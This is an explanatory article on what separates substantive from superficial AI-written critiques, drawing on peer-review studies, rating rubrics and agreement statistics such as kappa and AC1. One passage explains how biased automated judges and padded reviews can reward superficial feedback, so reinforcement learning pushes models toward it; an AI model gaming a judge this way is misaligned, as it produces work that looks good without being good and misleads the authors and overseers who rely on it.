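# What makes AI-generated criticism substantive or superficial

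## What is AI feedback, and when is a critique called superficial?

AI feedback is a critique or rating that a language model writes. A critique is a text that points out flaws in a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, an argument, a computer program or another model's answer. It contains one or more criticisms, each an objection to one aspect of the work. A criticism is substantive if it is correct, matters to the work and is supported by evidence. It is superficial if it fails to meet any one of these conditions, even if its wording makes it seem substantive.

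Take an invented paper. Researchers gave a reading program to six of twelve schools, tested all 480 pupils at the end of the year, and report that pupils who had the program scored higher. One reviewer writes:

> The evaluation is promising but would benefit from stronger baselines and a deeper discussion of limitations.

Another writes:

> The significance test treats the 480 pupils as independent, but the program went to whole schools. Pupils in one school share teachers, so the real sample is much closer to twelve than to 480, and the p-value is too small. Could you rerun the test with the school as the unit?

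The comment about baselines is generic because a reviewer could attach it to almost any empirical paper. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written reviews, gives "stronger baselines" as an example of a formulaic phrase. The comment about schools has high specificity, meaning it is closely tied to an identifiable part of this paper and a definite fault in it. It is also actionable, since the authors can tell from it what to change.

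A reader can see all of that in the wording, but can't tell from it whether the comment about schools is true. The researchers may have used a model that allows for differences between schools, and the reviewer may have missed the paragraph. In that case the comment is wrong, and its detail makes the mistake more convincing. The comment about baselines might be valid if the paper compares the program with no reading lessons at all, though the authors would have to work that out for themselves. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) uses a five-point scale to rate specificity separately from correctness. The lowest level is feedback that "could fit almost any essay", and the instructions forbid coders to judge correctness or to score by length alone.

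*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes two critiques of a joke argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both critiques grant that the argument is valid and object, in nearly the same words, that the premises contain a hidden "ought". One critique places it in the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a mistake, because that premise only reports a belief. The other correctly places it in the premise that all her beliefs are true, which commits the speaker to her moral views. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the sound one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, gave the mistaken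 critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

### How peer review works

Much of the research on AI critique concerns peer review, the practice by which journals and conferences ask other researchers to examine a paper before they publish it. Most of the available data comes from conferences in machine learning and language processing, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*

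At a conference, several reviewers separately read each paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and give it a score, for instance from 1 (strongest reject) to 10 (strongest accept). An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees a batch of papers. The authors see the reviews and answer them in a rebuttal. The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper, and the area chair writes a meta-review that brings all of this together to inform the decision. Under the calendar of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers had four weeks from 29 May and authors had five days in July for the rebuttal. NeurIPS asks reviewers who change their minds during the discussion to revise their reviews and explain why. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) adds a pilot in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the rebuttal to guide the authors.

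At journals, an editor fills the area chair's role. According to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, an account from the publisher Springer Nature, editors pick reviewers who can assess different aspects of a paper. They then weigh the reviewers' arguments against the authors' replies, often over several rounds.

The text of a review can therefore give authors a specific claim to answer, which a score cannot. Authors can answer the comment about schools by pointing to the right paragraph or rerunning the test, and an area chair can then see who was right. A call for "deeper discussion" can't be rebutted because it makes no specific claim.

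### What a critic model does

A language model acting as a critic receives a piece of work and an instruction to find its flaws. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In one of its examples, a shopper buys two four-packs of razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. A model calculated the price as 75 cents a razor. In its critique, the same model noted that the shopper pays for only one pack, which makes the price 25 cents a razor.

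Papers are longer, and their faults are less clear-cut. According to Wu and colleagues, models given only a plain request for a review tend to produce generic, overly positive feedback, so developers have built more elaborate systems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in stages. The model examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter to check calculations and a web search to find related work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and mismatches with the paper, and revises it.

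Luo and colleagues write that a capable critic can evaluate work and supply a signal for training models. When a person reads the evaluation, it serves as advice. Biswas and colleagues ran their system at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review. The reviews gave no scores, replaced no human reviewers and cost less than a dollar per paper. AI can also advise reviewers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) cites a system at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, that commented on vagueness, misreadings of the paper and unprofessional language in reviewers' drafts.

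AI feedback meant to make reviews less superficial can itself be superficial. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers described drawbacks more often than benefits, and several called the feedback generic or compared it to a checklist. One complained of being told to be more detailed without being told how. Another simply ignored the feedback, which a model in training cannot do.

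### Feedback as a training signal

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the responses it should imitate. For reviewing, the examples are papers paired with expert reviews. OpenReviewer, one of the systems in Wu and colleagues' survey, was trained on 79,000 such examples. Wu and colleagues regard fine-tuning as mainly a way to teach style and structure.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model writes responses, each response receives a score, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. If four reviews of one paper score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the model becomes more likely to write reviews like the one that scored 4.

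That score is the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase it. For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for example by checking whether code passes a set of tests. No such program exists for reviews, so the reward has to be a proxy for a quality that nobody has measured directly.

Such rewards can come from an automated judge, a language model instructed to score a text. The instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge in *ActReview* (2026) scores review comments from 0 to 5, giving a 2 to comments that are "only loosely relevant or mostly generic". It is instructed to give no credit for extra length unless the added text is accurate and useful.

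Developers use AI feedback in training largely because it is cheap. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and one from a language model under a cent. In Constitutional AI, an early example from Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and developers fine-tune a model on the revised answers. A model also picks which of two answers better follows a principle, and developers use those choices in reinforcement learning.

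Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements have little noise and more bias. Random errors in human ratings average out as more ratings are collected. But an automated judge that consistently overrates smooth, general comments will repeat that error however many scores it gives, and reinforcement learning on those scores will push a model towards writing such comments.

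### Counting good criticisms: precision and recall

Precision is the share of a critic's criticisms that are good, and recall is the share of the known good criticisms that the critic raised. Suppose experts have agreed on ten sound criticisms of a paper, and a model raises eight criticisms, of which six are on the experts' list and two are misreadings. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If a model raised forty criticisms, with nine on the list and the other 31 worthless, its recall would be 90% but its precision would be under 23%. A model that raised only one criticism, also on the list, would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

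Both figures depend on the experts' list. A sound criticism that the experts overlooked counts as a false alarm until somebody checks it.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Somebody has to decide which criticisms are good, and one test of such decisions is whether independent raters reach the same ones. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 criticisms are correct:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
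|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 84 | 7 | 91 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the simplest measure. The raters agree on 84 + 2 criticisms, or 86%. But two people who said "correct" most of the time without reading anything would also agree often. Chance-corrected measures therefore subtract the agreement expected from chance and divide by the most that remained possible:

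(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form but estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses how often each rater gives each label. Both raters say "correct" 91% of the time, so if they labeled at random at that rate, they would both say "correct" in 0.91 × 0.91 of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.09 × 0.09, for a total of 0.836. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.15. For two raters and two classes, AC1 estimates chance agreement as twice the product of the two class shares, which is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or 0.164. AC1 is then (0.86 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or about 0.83.

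Kappa and AC1 diverge because nearly all the criticisms fall in one class. As that class grows, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, leaving the raters almost no room to exceed it, while AC1's estimate falls towards 0. If the raters instead agreed that 43 of 100 criticisms were correct and 43 incorrect, with the 14 disagreements split evenly in each direction, agreement would still be 86%, but both methods would estimate chance agreement at 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.72. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the statistician Kilem Gwet holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5 and attributes kappa's odd behaviour to estimates above that.

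Real data show the same pattern as the worked case. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. The evaluators classified nearly every trial as "individual". Agreement was 84.2%, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had pairs of scientists judge 908 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On whether a criticism was correct, agreement was 85.8%, kappa 0.28 and AC1 0.82. On whether its evidence was sufficient, which the scientists judged for 583 of the criticisms, agreement was 88.0%, kappa 0.12 and AC1 0.86.

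Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 throughout, and Kim and colleagues make it their main measure and describe values above 0.8 as "almost perfect". That label comes from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. The low kappa is also worth taking seriously, because the raters agree that most criticisms are correct but hardly agree on which ones are incorrect, and anyone looking for superficial criticism needs to know which ones those are. In the table above, at least one rater called 16 of the criticisms incorrect, but the two agreed on only 2 of those.

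### The cost of checking

Anyone can check the razor critique with a little arithmetic. To check the comment about schools, a rater has to find the analysis, know why grouped data can distort a significance test, and make sure that no appendix already deals with the problem. That is most of what the reviewer needed to write the comment.

The studies that did check carefully show roughly how long it takes. Kim and colleagues matched 45 scientists to papers in their own subfields, and the scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes on average for a short argument with a short critique.

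Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check a critique judge it by visible features such as length, fluency and a confident tone. In an experiment in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), reviews with useless padding scored an average of 4.29, against 3.73 for the shorter originals. The form of a critique can also influence careful readers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* suggests that a detailed AI critique may affect which issues human supervisors attend to.

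Such signs sometimes correlate with quality, which makes it harder to notice when a rater relies on them alone. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The researchers suspect that a judge could do well on their data just by recognising the style.

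## What must a criticism do to count as substantive?

Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate criticisms of *Nature*-family papers on the three conditions for a substantive criticism. The scientists rated each criticism separately, because two reviewers can recommend the same decision but name entirely different faults.

### Three tests in a fixed order

The scientists first judged whether a criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated, and they had to mark it as not correct if they had "any slight doubt". They then rated the criticisms that passed on three levels of significance. A significant criticism is insightful and would help to improve the paper. A marginally significant one, such as a note about a typo or advice to try another journal, may stay in the review but does little to improve the paper. The lowest level is for comments so minor that the reviewer should have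 left them out. For criticisms above that level, the scientists also judged whether the reviewer had supported the main point with enough evidence or concrete reasoning.

Each test makes sense only for criticisms that passed the one before. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper that projects air pollution in China and objected that the authors had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. An uncorrected bias of that kind could distort the projections, but the authors had calibrated their figures against measurements from 2012 to 2017, and the expert who rated the comment cited the relevant lines. Calling the criticism significant would credit the model with finding a problem that the paper doesn't have. Similarly, the quality of the evidence for a criticism hardly matters if the criticism is too minor to belong in the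 review.

The order also limits what the evidence score measures. Raters never judge the evidence for a criticism they have marked as incorrect, so a reviewer could back false criticisms with long, accurate quotations without changing the score. Kim and colleagues therefore also count "fully positive" criticisms, which are correct, significant at the highest level and sufficiently evidenced.

Correctness and evidence are separate tests, although readers usually learn from the evidence that a criticism is correct. An expert may know that a criticism is true even when the reviewer gives no reason for it, but an author without that knowledge couldn't tell it from a guess.

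### Target, objection and evidence

To decide whether two reviewers have made the same criticism, Kim and colleagues divide each criticism into a target, an objection and evidence. The target is the part of the paper being criticised, and the objection is what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it. If one reviewer complains that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another that its colour scheme is inaccessible, their criticisms share a target but not an objection. If both complain about the error bars but quote different sentences from the methods section, only their evidence differs.

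In the comment about the reading program, the target is the significance test. The objection is that the test treats 480 pupils as independent, which makes the p-value too small. The evidence is that the program went to whole schools, where pupils share teachers. A rater judges whether the criticism is correct by checking the objection against the target. To judge the criticism's significance, the rater asks how much of the paper depends on that target and how badly the objection damages it. The call for "stronger baselines" has a vague target and no evidence, so a rater would have to supply most of the criticism before judging it.

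Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, use a finer division from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim rests on data and a warrant explains why the data bear on the claim. In the school example, the data are that the program went to whole schools, and the warrant is that pupils with the same teachers tend to have similar scores. Without the warrant, a reader might not see why the assignment matters.

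A criticism can have all these parts and still concern something minor. Yang and colleagues scored the weaknesses listed in reviews of machine-learning papers from 1, for a bare claim, to 5, for one that also deals with counterarguments. On a sample of 600 papers, human reviewers averaged 1.58 and Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, averaged 1.77. When the researchers told Gemma 3 to focus on the concerns of expert reviewers, its average rose to 2.96, but the share of its weaknesses that concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or limitations rose only from 38% to 41%, compared with 45% for human reviewers.

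That share is only a rough measure of importance, since the comment about schools would count as procedural but might still overturn the paper's main result. The labels are also rough, because Gemma 3 assigned them and agreed with a human coder on whether a weakness contained reasoning in only 65% of 150 cases. Still, argument depth increased substantially, with no comparable change in what the model criticised.

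### Rating an argument when nobody knows the answer

A rater can check a scientific criticism against the paper and its data, but many philosophical disputes have nothing similar to check against. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. For example, whether humans have free will is conceptual, but whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Their dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

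The researchers argue that people can rate the arguments in such disputes more easily than the conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it produces the most good overall. Bob could reply with trolley problems, cases in which moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences. Or he could reply that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. A rater who doesn't know whether utilitarianism is true can still see that both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The trolley problems are more central to her theory, while the point about infinity is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. If Alice has limited her theory to finite cases, the point about infinity is almost irrelevant.

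Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify this approach in theory. They point instead to philosophy, where few big debates have ended but both sides often agree on which arguments are important. The approach has a limit. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critic simply denies it, the rater has to take a view on whether God exists.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

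| Scale | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critic means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism? |
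| Single issue | Does the critic keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A high dead weight score is bad, and calling a critique "single issue" is a description rather than praise. The complaint that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critic explains which complexities are missing and why they matter. A bad argument is not dead weight, because the critic at least tried to make a case.

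These scales only partly match the three tests for scientific criticisms. Kim and colleagues' raters judge whether the main point is correct, whereas correctness here covers every statement in the critique. A critic who refutes a position but adds a false aside loses marks for correctness and keeps full marks for strength. Centrality also differs from significance because it concerns what would follow if the claims under attack were false, so even a mistaken critique can score 1 for centrality.

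### Why multiply strength by centrality?

Centrality and strength are both proportions, so their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X is 50% likely, that Y is independently 50% likely, and that either would be enough for Z. The probability of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If a critic only makes X half as likely, the strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Calculating Z's probability directly gives the same result, since it falls from 75% to 62.5%, which is one sixth less.

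Averaging a criticism's strength and centrality scores would be too generous. A complete refutation of an irrelevant footnote would score 1 for strength and 0 for centrality, which average to 0.5 but multiply to 0.

Another reason Cooper and colleagues multiply strength by centrality is that critics rarely state exactly what they are attacking. A critic might write that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail it, but the criterion isn't important. One rater might take the target to be approval voting as a whole and record a failed attack on something central. Another might take the target to be the narrow claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and record a successful attack on something marginal. The product is low either way. The researchers found this ambiguity so common that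 they don't try to settle disagreements about strength alone or centrality alone.

A critic also cannot raise the product of centrality and strength by adding objections that fail. If a critic refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.4, strength is 1 and the product is 0.4. If the critic also attacks the rest of the position without success, centrality rises to 1 but strength falls to 0.4, so the product is still 0.4.

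Raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the text is unclear and full of errors.

### Two critiques of one argument

The argument about Aunt Dahlia shows how much a critique's strength can depend on the reason the critic gives. The argument has two premises, one about what she believes and one that all her beliefs are true, and its proponent says both are purely descriptive. Two critics deny this. The whole argument depends on that point, so all three raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1. Both critiques were also clear and had no dead weight. But for strength, the raters gave 0, 0 and 0.1 to the critic who located the hidden "ought" in the premise about what she believes, and all gave 1 to the critic who located it in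 the premise that her beliefs are true.

To see why the first of these fails, imagine someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations:

1. She can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. She simply thinks that Aunt Dahlia is mistaken. The premise reports a fact about a person's mind and makes no moral claim.
2. She can't then also accept that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. If they were, Bertie would have an obligation, and she thinks there are none.
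3. The moral commitment therefore enters with the premise that all the beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

The sound critique makes that last point explicit. The failed one has only the observation that the premise about the belief "already contains an 'ought'". In Toulmin's terms, the data are accurate, since the word is there, but the warrant is missing. It would have to be that any sentence containing "ought" makes a moral claim. That is false, because "Aunt Dahlia often uses the word 'ought'" contains the word without making a moral claim.

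The failed critique reads well partly because it correctly concludes that the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". Hidden moral premises are also a familiar fault in arguments of this kind. A reader who checks the critique by looking for the word "ought" will find it, and Claude Opus 4 did essentially that.

### A correct critique of a lesser point

Another critique in the dataset is correct but attacks only part of the position. The position is a short case for approval voting because it is simple, lets voters express their views honestly without strategy, keeps similar candidates from splitting the vote, and leads more kinds of candidates to stand.

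The critic disputes only the claim about strategy. Suppose Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. The most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone. Approval voting therefore does make her think strategically. Four raters scored the critique as follows, with the product worked out here from their scores:

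| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Strength | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Strength × centrality | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

All four raters gave the criticism at least 0.96 for correctness. Their strength scores differ by as much as 0.39, but the products differ by at most 0.13 and the overall scores by only 0.08. The raters nearly agreed on how much damage the criticism did, but disagreed about how to divide that damage between the component scores.

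The critique is clear and correct, and it has a good example. Its overall score of about 0.3 is close to the average for the dataset and means that most of the case for approval voting holds. The critique is still substantive, because the position describes honest voting as one of the system's key advantages and the critic gives a good reason to doubt it.

### Hard cases

Some criticisms are correct but trivial, such as pointing out a typo. Refuting a claim that nobody made is also trivial, but harder to notice. In an example from Cooper and colleagues' rubric, someone argues that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critic replies that it doesn't necessarily make them dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. The reply is true and has evidence, but it doesn't contradict the claim that such agents are potentially dangerous,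 so its centrality is very low. Raters score points just as harshly when they are "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know them. If someone recommends a policy for one advantage, the reply that it could have other downsides deserves a strength of 0 unless the critic names one.

Other criticisms would be important if true, but the critic gives no support for them. Under the rubric, both "The position does not justify its claims" and an appeal to what most philosophers think should generally score 0 for strength. If the critic picks out one particular claim as unjustified, the score is still low, unless the claim is obviously suspect. This exception seems right, because a critic needs to say less against a claim that is already implausible. An unsupported criticism may turn out to be true, but it is superficial in the sense that the critic has left others to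 find out whether it is.

A critic can also be right for the wrong reason, as with the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The raters gave almost no credit for its correct verdict, and giving more would have rewarded luck. Cooper and colleagues report that models sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident" and then write something that shows they haven't understood it. In one case, a critique opened with a correct point but gave an example so wrong that it made the critique more confusing, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give. Their general rule is that a bad example doesn't reduce strength unless it changes what the critic appears to mean.

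One of Kim and colleagues' cases is less clear. A paper on temperature and COVID-19 deaths used a statistical test to show that deaths during heatwaves and cold snaps followed a different pattern in the pandemic years. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that there were too few such events for the test to be reliable. The expert found a more basic fault. The paper treated regional figures from the same event as independent, which the test doesn't allow however many events there are. The expert still called the comment "genuinely useful", because the objection was defensible and drew attention to a test that needed another look. The Aunt Dahlia critic, by contrast, pointed to the wrong premise, so anyone who followed the advice would have looked in the wrong place.

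Reviewers often ask questions instead of objecting. Yang and colleagues treat weaknesses and questions separately, as diagnoses and inquiries, because the conference they studied asks reviewers to list them in different sections. But many questions contain a diagnosis. "Could you rerun the test with the school as the unit?" implies that the original test was wrong, and a rater can judge that implied claim like any other. Similarly, under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, the hedged criticism "X may not be true" counts as an attack on X just as much as "X is false", and its strength depends on the reasons given. A question that only requests missing information, such as the age of the pupils, contains no claim to judge. It may be worth asking, but it isn't a criticism unless leaving the information out is itself a fault.

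### Does a criticism have to be actionable?

None of the three tests directly measures whether a criticism is actionable, meaning that an author can tell from it what to change. But raters judging significance do consider whether a point is "constructive to enhance the paper", and some of Kim and colleagues' experts clearly cared about actionability.

One paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to explain brain abnormalities in patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these diseases may alter gene activity. The expert agreed that the objection was accurate but called it "non-constructive" because the authors couldn't realistically fix the problem, as no equivalent atlas of patients' brains exists. In a paper on farming and biodiversity, Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the authors' projections for more intensive farming didn't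 fit their own description of their models. The expert's only complaint there was that the review didn't suggest how to address the problem.

The argument for requiring a substantive criticism to be actionable is that peer review is supposed to improve papers, and it doesn't help authors much to hear about a fault they can do nothing about. But editors and readers also use criticism to decide how far to believe a result. Suppose the researchers had tried the reading program in one school and compared it with one other. No reanalysis could separate the effect of the program from every other difference between the two schools. Only a new study could fix the problem, which would make the criticism more serious. Even authors who can't repair their data can usually claim less. The brain researchers could have acknowledged the limitation, which Kim and colleagues say a human reviewer would typically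 ask for.

Advice can also be actionable but wrong. Authors would know how to follow the suggestion to rerun the test by school, but the suggestion would be mistaken if their original analysis had already allowed for differences between schools.

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that reviews can become better argued while offering less guidance on revision. When they asked Gemma 3 to review like an expert, it gave much more developed arguments for the weaknesses it listed, but the share of its questions that pointed authors towards a concrete revision fell from 36% to 31%. The share for human reviewers was 44%. The comparison between argument and guidance is indirect, because the first was measured in weaknesses and the second in questions. Developers can also add remedies as a separate step, as Kim and colleagues did with a reviewing tool that attaches a proposed edit to every criticism.

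It therefore makes more sense to treat actionability as a virtue separate from substance. A criticism that correctly identifies an important problem is substantive even if it doesn't suggest a fix, though suggesting one makes it better.

### Is significance a matter of taste?

Significance is the most subjective of the three tests. Pairs of scientists chose the same level of significance for only 59.9% of 743 criticisms (an AC1 of 0.44), even though both scientists knew the subfield. They agreed more than 85% of the time on correctness and evidence. Part of the gap arises because significance has three levels and the other tests have two answers each.

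Fields also have their own standards. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert confirmed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to an ecology paper whose models explained 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive.

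A judgement that depends on a field's norms isn't arbitrary, because people who know the field can be right or wrong about what those norms are. A reviewer can learn what counts as a strong result in ecology, for example. But norms can be bad. Outsiders can't reproduce the physics analysis, whether or not physicists expect to reproduce it, and an expert from the field may be the least likely to question that custom. Such cases call for separate judgements about whether the paper meets its field's standard and whether that standard is good enough.

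Cooper and colleagues offer evidence on how much of the disagreement is taste. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings. Their instructions were to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the seven ratings, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and from 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards.

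Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps on correctness often arose because someone had estimated the share of true statements by eye and got it wrong. Before the discussion, the main rater rechecked most of her scores with ratings from language models at hand, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.12 to 0.08. She felt that looking again had helped much more than the models' ratings, so much of her initial difference seems to have been oversight.

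The raters' scores ended up within 0.3 of one another on the vast majority of the critiques they had disagreed about. The raters also largely agreed on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which would be surprising if they were just rewarding critiques whose conclusions they agreed with.

Three large disagreements remained among the raters. One was about how to interpret a text. Another concerned a critique of the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critic compared a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs after birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters scored the critique's strength from 0.30 to 0.83, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. The third concerned the objection that enforcing ethnic quotas in every residential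 district would violate people's right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about how far anyone proposing such quotas would already have considered this, and their scores for the objection's strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70.

The experiment's design made agreement more likely in some ways. The raters were a small group, several of whom had built the dataset together, and the researchers compared each person's final scores with an average that included those scores. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study reached 60% agreement on significance without a training session or any discussion of their ratings. Nobody has tested how much of the 40% disagreement would remain after discussion.

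## Does being specific make a comment substantive?

Being specific doesn't guarantee that a comment is substantive. A reviewer can describe in detail a fault that the paper doesn't have, and a fairly general objection is sometimes fatal. But judging whether a criticism matters takes an expert, and experts often disagree. Specificity is easier to recognise, sometimes without opening the paper, and several conferences have tried to improve their reviews by asking for more of it.

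### Place, fault and remedy

A reviewer can be specific about where a problem is, what it is or how to fix it, and can do any of these without the others. In a review of the reading program, "The significance test needs more work" would identify the location but not the problem. "The p-values are too small because the data are grouped" would identify the problem, but if the paper had several analyses, the authors might not know which one the reviewer meant. "Use a model that allows for differences between groups" would offer a fix, but the authors would have to guess what problem it solves.

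Researchers who score reviews define specificity differently. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, rates "grounding specificity" by how explicitly a comment refers to part of the paper and how clearly it identifies the issue. It uses a separate scale for whether authors would know how to make the suggested change. *PRISM* (2026), another benchmark, requires only that a comment pinpoint something concrete, such as a section or an equation. The judge in *ActReview* looks for all three parts together and prefers "specific what, exact where, and step-by-step how" to longer but vaguer advice. "Figure 2 is confusing" could therefore get full marks for specificity under one scheme and a middling score under another.

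*PRISM* scores specificity alongside other qualities. An automated judge splits a review into comments that each make a single point, then rates each comment from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, solution and tone. The total divided by 10 is the comment's constructiveness score, and the review's score is the average over its comments. The comment about schools might well get 2 on every scale, for a perfect score of 1. It could get that score even if the researchers had already allowed for differences between schools, because a judge can rate all five qualities without checking whether the objection is true. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) provides 1,430 review comments with human labels for actionability, grounding and specificity, verifiability, and helpfulness, but it also has no separate label for truth. The judge in *ActReview* does score technical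 accuracy separately.

### The substitution test

A quick way to spot a generic comment is to ask whether it would still seem apt if attached to another paper. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, similarly warns reviewers in its guidelines that "it would be nice/more complete to add X" fits most papers, and is a valid criticism only if the paper's argument depends on X.

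The table applies the test to five comments. The one about Figure 2 comes from a real review quoted in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), and the one about German comes from a review quoted in *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Comment | Other papers it would seem to fit | What would tie it to this paper |
|---|---|---|
| "The contribution is not novel" | Almost any | The earlier work that the paper repeats |
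| "More baselines are needed" | Almost any with an experiment | A named method, and the claim that depends on the comparison |
| "Fig. 2 is very hard to understand" | Almost any with two figures | What exactly a reader can't make out |
| "The evaluation is done on German data only" | Any that tests only German | A reason to expect different results in other languages |
| The significance test treats pupils as independent, but the program went to whole schools | Trials that assign whole groups and analyse individuals | Nothing more |

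Naming a place in the paper does little by itself to make a comment substantive, as the comment on Figure 2 shows. The test's result is also a matter of degree. Even the comment about schools would fit some other trials, but it would be plainly wrong about most papers, whereas someone could ask for another baseline in almost any paper.

ACL Rolling Review suggests how to make vague comments specific. Instead of writing "X is not clear", a reviewer should say what is missing from the description of X. A reviewer who thinks a paper isn't novel should name the similar work, which must have appeared at least three months before the submission deadline. The guidelines also recommend naming methods and datasets rather than citing line numbers, so that an area chair can follow the objection without opening the paper.

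### Shuffling feedback between papers

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a kind of automated substitution test. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for feedback on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR. On average, 30.85% of its points on the journal papers matched those of an individual human reviewer, compared with 39.23% for the ICLR papers.

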